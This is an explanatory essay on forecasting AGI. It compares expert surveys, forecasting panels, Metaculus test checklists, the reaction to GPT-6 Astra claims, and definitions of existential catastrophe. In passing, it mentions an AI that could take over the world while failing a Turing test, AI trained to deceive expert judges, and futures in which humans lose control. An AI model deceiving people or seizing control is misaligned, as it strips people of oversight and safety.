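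Grace and colleagues call this surprising and say they don't know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. One is that people were told to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption" only in the HLMI question. Someone who expects a war or a collapse could consistently give FAOL a lower probability, but they would have to think disruption quite likely. A respondent who gives HLMI an 80% chance by 2116 without disruption would have to put the chance of a major disruption at 37.5% or more to give FAOL only 50% by then, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That isn't absurd over 93 years, but it seems high for a typical respondent, and this explanation doesn't account for the ten-year gap between the 10% dates.

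The order of the questions is another possible explanation. Before giving a date for FAOL, but not for HLMI, people had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an existing occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of a job that is hard to automate may well give a later date for all jobs.

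Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". The jobs they named as likely to be among the last to become automatable only weakly support this. Computer and mathematical jobs were named most often, with 91 answers, followed by scientists with 77. Healthcare practitioners, many of whom do physical work, came third with 56. Some respondents may also have answered as if FAOL meant that employers had adopted the machines, even though they were told to think of "feasibility, not adoption".

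The survey can't separate these explanations. I think question order is the most likely, but a later survey could easily test that by dropping the warm-up for half of the respondents.

The year 2116 is also less reliable than it looks, because half of the respondents gave probabilities only for dates up to 50 years ahead. Their probabilities for dates after 2073 come entirely from the fitted curve. It is therefore safer to read the FAOL result as "many decades later than HLMI" than as a forecast for a particular year. The HLMI and FAOL results are 24 and 93 years from the date of the survey, respectively, and a reader who is shown only one won't know that the other exists.

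### Asking for years or for probabilities

The same survey contains a cleaner experiment, which kept the definition fixed and changed only the answer format. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, estimated in how many years HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible (the fixed-probabilities format). The other half estimated the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years (the fixed-years format).

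People who named years reached 50% after 17 years, or about 2040, while those who named probabilities reached it after 34 years, or about 2057. The published forecast of 2047 gives the two groups equal weight. The earlier surveys found an effect in the same direction, and Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate.

Two surveys that use the same definition word for word could still differ by 17 years because of the answer format alone. But the format can't explain why the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, because both surveys combined the two formats. Even the group with the later forecast in 2023 expected HLMI in 34 years, sooner than the 37 years forecast by the combined 2022 sample.

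Respondents also had real differences of opinion. Those who did their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. Respondents didn't seem to realise how widely they disagreed. Of the 671 asked how far their view of when HLMI would exist differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

### What has changed since 2023

Quoting 2047 as AI researchers' current view would be a mistake. The HLMI date moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the year after ChatGPT's release. More than three years have passed since then.

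Some of the survey's narrower forecasts already look far too slow. Respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. In November 2026, three years later, AI helped to produce a machine-verified proof of one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis. The survey's task allowed no further human input once the machine had its list of problems, and VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) says that human researchers still "supply the initial strategies", so a careful resolver might say that the milestone hasn't happened yet. But somebody who had used the survey to plan for 2050 would still have been badly wrong about what they cared about.

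Other forecasts usually erred in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. AI experts had underestimated progress. So had superforecasters (generalists with a record of high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments), who did worse than the experts. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. According to Todd, a reader would have done well to expect what they promised within six months to arrive in six to 18 months. This is a reason to shift old expert forecasts earlier, but it doesn't show how far, because success at mathematics and coding isn't a direct measure of how soon machines could do every job.

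### What the LEAP panel forecast

A more recent source is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members include AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026 in which panel members answered questions about AGI.

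LEAP's definition covers a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- **Performance:** in every occupation that is mainly non-physical, and in all sectors, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job. The benchmark is how well people did those jobs in 2025.
- **Cost:** running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

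The panelists forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists, rather than directly forecasting when it would exist. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this agreement would happen before 2100. Assuming it happens at all, the median forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

Those years apply only if the panel agrees before 2100, so the overall probability is the conditional one multiplied by 0.8. The chance by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. It is about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. If the conditional probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 62.5% around 2057, which brings the overall probability to 50%. These figures are approximate, because multiplying two medians doesn't give the median of the probabilities implied by each person's answers. For example, someone who gave a low chance of AGI this century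 may also have given a late year.

The heading above these results gives 2050 as the experts' median date for AGI without saying that the median is conditional, so a reader would naturally take it to mean a 50% chance of AGI by then. The experts gave the condition an 80% chance of being met, so their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047, so their overall chance by that year is about 40% too.

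The page also has a footnote to the phrase "AGI timelines" that describes the question differently from the main text, as being about the first year in which a commercial system beats "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Top performance is a higher standard than the 90th percentile, but the footnote has no cost limit, doesn't require success in every occupation and doesn't mention the panel's agreement. A system could meet either definition without meeting the other, so the footnote can't be used even as a conservative substitute. The definition in the main text is much more complete and is the one to quote.

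LEAP also asked how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that it would be at least comparable to agriculture, on a scale of technologies devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. This is compatible with a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, because neither event requires the other. AI could transform society without beating good professionals in every office job, and the panel might take years to agree that AI had met that standard.

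### Current forecasts side by side

Several forecasters published newer numbers in autumn 2026. One was the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. Its latest forecasts, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), cover two milestones. The first, Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), is reached when a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's best human researchers without any AI. The second, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), is the top-expert definition from the previous section, but the update words it in two ways. In one place TED-AI can "automate all white-collar work", and in another it beats top human experts "at virtually all tasks". Software that did every office job only adequately would meet the first wording but not the second.

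Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told the Wall Street Journal in October that AGI was two to three years away. Two reports of the interview define AGI differently. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* defines it as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. A report in Chinese, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), defines it as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. "All" is a much harder standard than "a broad range", and it fits better with the "Einstein Test" that Hassabis has proposed, which is whether an AI that knows only what people knew in 1911 could come up with general relativity.

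Shane Legg, another DeepMind founder, gives a 65% chance of "minimal AGI", a system that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, before 2028. He calls the estimate provisional (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, 2026). Metaculus has separate questions on "weakly general" and "general" AI, each of which resolves on a fixed list of tests.

| Forecaster and date | Event | Forecast |
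|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | Most panelists agree that an affordable commercial system beats 90th-percentile professionals at 90% of the tasks in every non-physical occupation | 80% before 2100; median 2050 if it happens; about 40% by 2050 overall |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 (Lifland and colleagues) | SAR: a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best humans without AI | Likely in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows AI down |
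| AI Futures Project, November 2026 (Lifland and colleagues) | TED-AI: better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028, depending on the author |
| Shane Legg, November 2026 | Minimal AGI: can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do | 65% before 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis, October 2026 (澎湃新闻) | All the cognitive abilities of the human mind | Two to three years away; no probability given |
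| Metaculus users, autumn 2026 (Metaculus) | "Weakly general" AI passes the easier list of tests | September 2027 (range September 2026 to November 2029) |
| Metaculus users, autumn 2026 (Metaculus) | "General" AI passes the harder list of tests | November 2030 (range March 2028 to October 2036) |

The last column contains different kinds of forecast. Some are probabilities by a date and some are dates by which an event is as likely as not, while Hassabis gives a window without saying how confident he is in it. A single year can also be a forecaster's most likely year instead of the median. Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to their scenario in November 2025 saying that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI, and that their medians were somewhat later. The median is later than the most likely year when a forecast has a long tail of later dates. Someone might think 2027 is likelier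 than any other single year and still give AGI less than a 50% chance of arriving by the end of it.

One prominent forecast can't go in the table because it doesn't define AGI. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ends its list of nine predictions for the next 12 months with "AGI 2027". The report grades its predictions every year, and scored last year's ten as two right, five partly right and three wrong. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that without a definition, it is unclear how anyone will grade the AGI prediction.

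### Gaps that definitions can and can't explain

Legg and Hassabis may not disagree. A system with every cognitive ability of the human mind, as Hassabis's definition requires, could also do what people typically do, which is Legg's standard for minimal AGI. Hassabis's AGI should therefore come later than Legg's. Their forecasts fit that order, since Legg thinks minimal AGI will probably arrive before 2028 and Hassabis's window runs from late 2028 to late 2029.

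The AI Futures Project is forecasting a harder technical achievement than LEAP, because TED-AI has to beat top experts while LEAP's system only has to beat the 90th percentile. Yet the project's least confident forecaster gives TED-AI a 35% chance of arriving before 2028, while the LEAP experts' answers imply only about a 20% chance of their own version of AGI by 2039.

The LEAP question also requires that a company sells the system, that it isn't too expensive, and that most of the panel agrees it qualifies. Reconciling 35% with 20% would require at least a 43% chance that one of these requirements, or a deliberate slowdown, delays a yes until after 2039 (1 − 0.20/0.35 = 0.43). For the author who gives 65%, the figure is 69%. Even this assumes that if TED-AI doesn't arrive before 2028, LEAP's AGI has no chance of arriving in the following 11 years. I don't think many people on either side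 would accept those assumptions, so most of the gap must come from disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

Some of the difference may come from the six months between the two forecasts. The AI Futures authors changed their minds mainly because of a report from METR, which measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. The LEAP panelists couldn't have known this in May. As recently as August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had written in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines "haven't changed much". The most optimistic of them then gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By November, all of them thought it would probably arrive in 2027. The definition stayed the same, so this shift came from new evidence and how they read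 it.

LEAP's members also seem to have expected slower progress. The median expert forecast that by the end of 2026, the best AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80% success. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported a task length of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

### How much of the disagreement is about definitions

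Sarma and colleagues conclude that differences in definition explain only some of the disagreement about AGI. They say that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

The second half of that finding has good support. Anthropic predicted that "powerful AI" would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* took its definition from an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which describes a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to use a computer as a remote worker would. The post gave such a system around a 6% chance of existing by early 2027. It had to make the definition more precise, and Anthropic might not accept every detail, but the disagreement is far too large for those details to explain.

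Close colleagues can also disagree when they use the same model and definition. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. Both used the term to mean that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Another forecaster, commenting on the LessWrong copy of the update, expected the Automated Coder sooner than Lifland did but TED-AI later. If the two had been asked only about "AGI", those differences could have cancelled out and looked like agreement.

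Experts also disagree about events that need very little defining. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30%. People could disagree about how much human help to allow, but surely that wouldn't explain so large a gap.

Their evidence that definitions matter is weaker than it looks, because it rests partly on the 69 years between HLMI and FAOL. As shown above, those two dates are in the wrong order, so the content of the definitions can't explain the gap. It is better evidence that forecasts depend on how someone asks the question. The two Metaculus questions are a fairer comparison. Many of the same people probably answer both, the forecasts are from the same day, and the question with the harder list of tests has the later date, by a little over three years.

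The share of the difference between forecasts that comes from definitions can't be given as a single percentage, because the definition also determines which disagreements affect the answer. Sarma and colleagues identify three underlying disputes: whether larger versions of current AI systems will be enough, how quickly new abilities spread through the economy, and how fast AI will improve once it does AI research. Two people who disagree only about the second could give the same date for SAR but dates decades apart for AI that transforms the economy. Asking the same people about several of these events on the same day, in the same answer format and with the questions in a random order for each person, would help show where forecasters differ.

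## Turning AGI into a checklist of tests

The two Metaculus questions in the comparison above avoid the argument about what intelligence is by each listing four tests. Each question resolves to the date when the public first hears of a single AI system that can pass all four. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) lists the tests for "weakly general" AI, and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020) lists harder ones for "general" AI. Nearly 2,000 people have forecast each date. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve almost every problem in a very hard mathematics test, but both questions were still open, so Metaculus did not officially count any system as even weakly general.

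### The eight tests

In a Turing test, judges try to tell a machine from a person through conversation. A Winograd schema tests whether a machine can work out what a pronoun refers to. For example, in "The plumber paid the electrician because she had fixed the lights", you need to know why people get paid to tell that "she" is the electrician, because the grammar allows either reading.

Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces an early version of the weak list. Manifold, a site where people bet play money on forecasts, has a copy of the general list. Neither gives a reason for each test, so the reasons below are partly guesswork.

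| List | Test | Likely reason for it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Consistently pass the kind of Turing test that would earn the silver award of the Loebner Prize | Judges can ask about anything | Disputed |
| Weak | Score 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas | Requires common sense | Very probably passed |
| Weak | Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Combines reading a page with reasoning; the limit discourages memorising | Score very probably reached; limit hard to check |
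| Weak | Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms, with under 100 hours of play | Requires learning a new task quickly | The obstacle forecasters name most often |
| General | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges trying to expose the machine | Leaves time for hard questions | Unsettled |
| General | Assemble a 1:8 scale model Ferrari from written instructions | Requires physical skill | Unsettled |
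| General | Average 90% on Dan Hendrycks's exam-style questions, with at least 75% in every subject | Requires broad knowledge | Average very probably reached; every subject less certain |
| General | Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in the APPS programming test at the first attempt | Requires writing working code | Very probably within reach |

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, counted three of the four weak tests as passed, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited the Turing test to GPT-4.5, the Winograd test to GPT-3 and the SAT to GPT-4, which left only the Atari game. His count is looser than the actual criteria, which allow at most nine SAT exams in the training data. A test score can't show whether a model met that limit, and a model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more, so on a strict reading it could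 fail even if it answered every SAT question correctly.

The Winograd test's designers wanted questions that a program couldn't answer using statistics from large collections of text. But according to OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1*, statistical methods did far better than anticipated. A pass is therefore weaker evidence of common sense than seemed likely when Anthony chose the test.

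For the general list, the verdicts on exam questions and programming are inferred from how well current models do on much harder tests. But the exam requires at least 75% in every subject, so a perfect system could fail if enough of the official answers in one subject are wrong. The list also mentions a "circa-2021" model car, although the question opened in August 2020, so somebody almost certainly revised it. Forecasts from before and after the revision may be about different events.

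### A defunct prize and an old video game

The Loebner Prize was an annual contest for chatbots. Its $25,000 silver award was for the first program that judges couldn't distinguish from a person in a text conversation, and nobody ever won it. The last contest took place in September 2019, four months before Anthony's question opened. It had no human competitors, and visitors knew they were talking to programs, so no chatbot could have won silver that year.

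The criterion could still be used after the prize ended because it requires only a test "of the type" that would win. But the contest's rules had changed repeatedly. Judges had five minutes for a pair of simultaneous conversations in 2008, and 25 minutes from 2010. Metaculus administrators had to interpret the standard using transcripts of old contests, in which judges had asked chatbots Winograd questions. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) was still open for forecasts in September 2021, although the contest no longer existed. Metaculus resolved the question a month later, when it had five forecasters.

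Traders on Manifold's *AGI When?* discussed an experiment in which participants picked GPT-4.5 as the real person 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The conversations lasted five minutes, which is long enough under the 2008 rules but much too short under the 2010 rules.

*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) rated the Turing test the hardest of the four because it is the only one in which people try to make the machine fail. By Mollick's count, however, AI passed it while the test based on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge was still unpassed. The game requires a long series of correct moves before the player earns any points, so programs that learn by repeating whatever scored well get little to learn from. That made it a sensible test in 2020. By 2026 an AI company had little to gain from assigning engineers to it, and the forecast depends partly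 on whether anyone tries to pass the test, as with the Angry Birds competition mentioned earlier.

The rule that one system must pass everything makes this worse. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* describes the weak question as resolved "in spirit" since 2020, citing the language model GPT-3 and the Atari-playing program Agent57, but those were two separate programs. A trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against it because of the game and the "unified system" rule.

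Anthony used "unified" to mean that the system should be able to, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or describe its progress during the game. The aim was to exclude a bundle of specialised programs. It is unclear whether this also excludes a language model that writes a separate program to play the game. A company could also satisfy the rule by training one language model specifically on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and Montezuma's Revenge, but that model would not be general in any interesting sense.

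### Passing every test at once

A forecaster can think AI is likely to pass each test but unlikely to pass them all. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of passing each of four tests by some deadline. If the results are independent, the chance of passing all four is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. If AI will either pass all four or fail all four, the chance is 80%. The chance is lowest, at 20%, if AI will fail at most one test, because the four 20% chances of failure then add up to 80%.

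The answer for these lists is probably between 41% and 80%. General progress in AI helps with every test, which raises the figure, but obstacles that affect only one test, such as a lack of interest in an old game, lower it.

The question resolves only when the last remaining test is passed. Someone whose median for each of four independent tests is 2028 should therefore give a later median for the whole list, because the chance of all four being passed by 2028 is only 0.5⁴, or about 6%. That chance reaches 50% only when each test has about an 84% chance of having been passed, since 0.84⁴ is roughly 0.5. Once three tests have been passed, the forecast for the list is the same as the forecast for the fourth.

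Both questions can also resolve on a "confident credible statement by its developers" that a system meets the criteria, even if nobody has demonstrated it. A committee of the author and two AI experts can resolve the general question too, whereas the weak question uses a similar vote only for disputes. The resolution date is therefore when the last of the four tests is passed, unless one of these routes resolves the question earlier.

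### What the forecasts came to measure

At the end of October 2025, the median forecast on Anthony's question was 17 October 2027. By June 2026, Metaculus users had moved it later, to 23 June 2028, but by late October 2026 it was 3 September 2027. Over the same year, the median for general AI moved earlier, from June 2033 to November 2030. By early December 2026 it was 15 April 2030, according to Metaculus.

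Forecasters moved their date for the harder list about two and a half years earlier, and their date for the easier list six weeks earlier. This is partly because the easier list's date was only two years away and could not move much earlier. But we would also expect such a small change if that forecast had come to depend more on somebody running the tests than on progress in AI.

In late October 2026, Metaculus users' weak forecast gave a 25% chance to dates before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Some of this may come from forecasts that nobody had updated. But the question can resolve to a past date, because it uses the date when the public first learned of a system, even if the resolvers accept that system later. At least part of the forecast was therefore about how the resolvers would judge existing systems.

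A headline can't convey these details. The Decoder once reported that Metaculus predicted "a weak human-like AI in January 2026". A reader who saw only that phrase wouldn't know that the date could depend on an Atari game, and might conclude when January passed that forecasters had been too optimistic about AI. It's also unclear how many forecasters work from the criteria rather than from their general idea of AGI.

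The problem also affects other forecasts. Metaculus users expect superintelligent AI 28 months after weak AGI. If the weak AGI question resolves two years late because nobody ran a test, that gap will be two years shorter even though AI has developed in the same way.

The general list could have the opposite fault of being too weak. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* resolves on whether its author would be comfortable using the term AGI for the system that passes the list. In April 2026 the market gave a 76% chance that the list is too weak, though only seven people had traded. More question writers should forecast whether their own questions will match the concept they are meant to capture, which few think to do.

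### Using a longer Turing test instead

Barnett came to think the four-test list was out of date and replaced it with a single test in Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). "Long" means the AI talks to the judges for at least two hours. "Informed" means the judges and the human participants have an expert understanding of AI and the ways it fails. "Adversarial" means the judges try to expose the AI, and the human participants try to prove they are human.

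The AI passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human participants. With five humans, this means it must rank above at least one of them. If judges couldn't tell the AI from a person and ranked all six at random, they would put it above at least one human five times out of six. An AI can therefore meet the 50% threshold even if it is somewhat less convincing than a person.

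Barnett's version is a clear improvement because he defined the test by its procedure, so any competent group can run it, and because there is one obstacle instead of four. Somebody still has to recruit experts and pay for the test, however. In October 2025 the median forecast was 10 May 2029, from 175 forecasters, about a tenth as many as on the general question.

Manifold's *AGI When?* market resolves to the year in which an AI exists that is "capable of passing" a high-quality adversarial Turing test. The suggested criteria are Barnett's or those of a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. Because the AI only has to be capable of passing, nobody has to hold the test, but somebody then has to judge whether the AI would have passed. The rules were still marked as a draft in May 2026.

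Traders raised several objections to it:

- They knew of no planned test, except possibly one that the organisers of the Kurzweil–Kapor bet would hold in 2029.
- Companies have little reason to train an AI to deceive experts for hours, and good reasons not to.
- Judges might recognise an AI because it is obviously more capable than a person.
- If no AI qualifies by the end of 2048, the market resolves to 2049, so "2049" really means "2049 or later".

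The headline number also confused people. In April 2025 Manifold displayed an expected year of 2031, but one trader added up the probabilities for 2025 to 2029 and got 62%, which implies a median of 2029 or earlier. The site was showing the mean, which a small chance of a very late year can make much later than the median.

By May 2026 the expected year was 2046. Even if every later outcome counted as 2050, a mean of 2046 allows at most a 19% chance before 2030. Traders are unlikely to have become so much more pessimistic about AI itself in a year when it improved so quickly. They may have decided that nobody would hold a test, or lost interest in a market that could take decades to pay out.

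A comment on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* makes a more basic objection to Turing tests as a proxy. An AI could transform the economy or take over the world even if experts could still tell it from a human. It could also pass the test and change very little, for instance if it were too expensive to use in place of workers. Better rules for the conversation wouldn't fix either problem.

### The claims of September 2026

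OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At a press briefing, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the AGI era, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026). When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that AGI was now more of a mission or a spiritual concept. Three days later Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived". Revell (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. It was Huang's second such announcement of the year, and he had based the first on the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

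Within a week, the AGI Society, which supports research on general intelligence, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). It observes that neither Huang nor Brockman specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. It then compares Astra's results against tests that researchers have proposed, from Turing's original proposal to recent benchmarks. Some of those results are below.

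| Test | Astra's result | What someone might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 97.6% | Far beyond almost all humans |
| ARC-AGI-3 (learning unfamiliar environments), with software that preserves the model's reasoning between requests | 99.9% | Learns new tasks about as well as people |
| ARC-AGI-3, with standard software | 62.7% | Still has large gaps |
| OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer) | 72.6% | Useful but unreliable |
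| AutomationBench | 41.4% | Fails most of the tasks |
| Turing's imitation game | Only evidence from earlier GPT models | Unknown for Astra |

The same model's two ARC-AGI-3 scores differ by 37 percentage points. Preserving the reasoning could be seen as an unfair aid or as just letting the system work as its developer intended. Unless a checklist specified the software, the same model could pass or fail a requirement of "90% on ARC-AGI-3". ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the test also measures how many actions a system needs, because a completion score alone doesn't show how efficiently it learned. Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

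The required success rate matters as much as the software. Huxiu reports that Astra could work independently for 12 hours if the required rate was 50%, but for only 70 minutes if it was 80%.

The comparison also shows why it matters which system did what. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an unreleased model stronger than Astra produced the proof, and Astra then formalised and checked it. Independent experts had not yet confirmed the proof when the comparison came out. Even if the proof is correct, the other model's work doesn't count for Astra under a single-system rule.

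The people who ran or studied the tests were more cautious than the executives. ARC Prize said of Astra, "we are not claiming that it is AGI", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry, called the ARC result impressive but not proof of AGI, and expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He prefers a list of ten very different tasks that he drew up with Miles Brundage, on which eight successes would be strong evidence of generality.

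Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accepts the AGI label and accuses critics of changing the criteria. It points out that Marcus helped develop an earlier definition of AGI, and that several of the ten tasks look more like tests of superintelligence. The complaint is partly fair, but it applies equally to Huang, who never set any criteria. Huxiu argues that so much disagreement shows AGI hasn't arrived, but people who use different definitions could keep disagreeing however capable the system became.

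Brockman also said "For me personally, I do think we're there", but he was talking about AGI in general. A statement by the developers could resolve the Metaculus questions only if they said that Astra meets the listed criteria. This requirement keeps marketing from settling the questions. *Forecasting AGI* had warned of this danger in a market that depended on OpenAI announcing AGI, since the company might do so to promote its products.

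### Writing a checklist that lasts

A question writer can avoid most of these failures with a little more work at the start:

1. Write down the event you care about and, beside each test, what that test is supposed to show about it. If a replacement becomes necessary, the resolver will then know what it has to measure. Remove any test whose failure wouldn't make you doubt that the event had happened.
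2. Describe each test by its procedure instead of naming a prize or competition. Specify the judges, time limit, pass mark and number of attempts, and save a copy of the questions and answers. Leave out conditions that outsiders can't check, such as the exact contents of the training data. Questions written after the system's training ended are a better protection against memorising. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* goes further and lets judges design tasks that *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* would keep secret from the system beforehand.
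3. Define the system. State which tools and surrounding software it may use, whether it may call other models, and whether the developer may retrain it between tests.
4. Decide how many tests it must pass. If four independent tests have an 80% chance each, requiring three of them instead of all four raises the probability from 41% to 82%. With ten such tests, it is 11% for all ten and 68% for at least eight. Allowing a failure prevents one obscure test from blocking the answer, but any test that is truly essential should remain compulsory. Publish a separate forecast for each test too, so that readers can see which one is holding up the date.
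5. Name a fallback for every test and say exactly when it takes over, for example if the organiser closes, if more than 5% of the answers turn out to be wrong, or if nobody has tested a leading model for a year. Choose the fallback before anyone knows which systems would pass it.
6. Decide what happens if nobody runs the test or its fallback. The best solution is to set aside money and a date for running it. Otherwise, the rules could accept a pass on a harder test of the same ability, or let a panel estimate whether the system would pass. Also specify whether the answer is the date of the test or the date when the system became available.
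7. Appoint a backup resolver. The creator of Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* deleted their account, and traders had to discuss which rules should replace the original ones. If the criteria later need a substantial change, open a new question and leave the old forecasts attached to the old wording.
8. Try the list on current systems and on an imaginary one that passes everything but disappoints you. If you wouldn't accept the result, change the list before anyone forecasts on it.

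For the Atari test, the rules might require a system to explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play. If a year passed without a published attempt by a leading model, the resolver would spend up to $5,000 on running one. If that were impossible, the system would have to match the median new player on three games released after its training ended, with 20 hours of practice on each. If nobody could arrange that either, the resolver would drop the test and the question would depend on the other three. Forecasters would still have to estimate the likelihood of each outcome, but the question could no longer stay open indefinitely because of the Atari test.

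## Deciding what counts as an existential catastrophe

Fallback rules can keep a question about AGI resolvable because there is always some test a resolver could run. No such test exists for an existential catastrophe, and people who give a probability for one often have different outcomes in mind. Almost all of them count human extinction. Most writers on the subject also count some futures in which humans survive, but they disagree about which ones.

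### Extinction, potential and expected value

The term comes from *Existential Risks* (2002), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It covers any risk that could end in the destruction of all intelligent life that began on Earth, or could "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of the definition is for disasters that leave survivors. Bostrom sorted existential risks into four groups:

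- **Bangs:** intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster.
- **Crunches:** humans live on but can never become "posthuman", meaning much more capable and longer-lived.
- **Shrieks:** a posthuman society arises, but it is a very narrow version of what was possible and desirable.
- **Whimpers:** a posthuman society arises and then slowly and irrevocably loses almost everything we value.

A Nazi-style empire that lasted for ten years would be in none of these groups, because humanity could eventually recover from it.

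Bostrom's 2013 version of the definition is probably the most cited. It covers the "premature extinction" of Earth-originating intelligent life and the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The word "premature" is there because humanity will die out eventually whatever happens.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, tested this version on two imaginary dictatorships. In the first, a regime uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible and rules the world for thousands of years, until a supervolcano kills everyone. If only extinction counted, the catastrophe would be the eruption, even though the regime's takeover did most of the damage. Bostrom's definition correctly counts the takeover as the catastrophe.

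The second regime is the same except that people have a slight chance of escaping. If they do escape, the loss wasn't permanent, which is a problem for calling the takeover an existential catastrophe. But excluding the takeover would leave out something that we should try to avoid for exactly the same reasons. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore define an existential catastrophe as "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value". Value here means whatever we care about, and expected value is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probabilities.

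The choice between these two definitions can change a forecast. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance of a global dictatorship and, if one arises, a 30% chance that people would eventually overthrow it and recover fully. Under the expected-value definition, the probability of an existential catastrophe is 10%, because the takeover would destroy most of the expected value even if people later recovered it. If the loss has to be permanent, the probability is 7%.

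In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) returned to a definition based on potential, describing an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". This can happen through extinction, a permanent collapse of civilisation, or an inescapable dystopia.

### Four outcomes and four truthful answers

For forecasts about AI, it helps to split Ord's dystopias into those in which humans have lost control and those in which they haven't. The table below gives an imaginary forecaster's probabilities for the four resulting outcomes. I chose the numbers only to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

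| Outcome | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 3% | 3% |
| Unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, with survivors | 1% | 4% |
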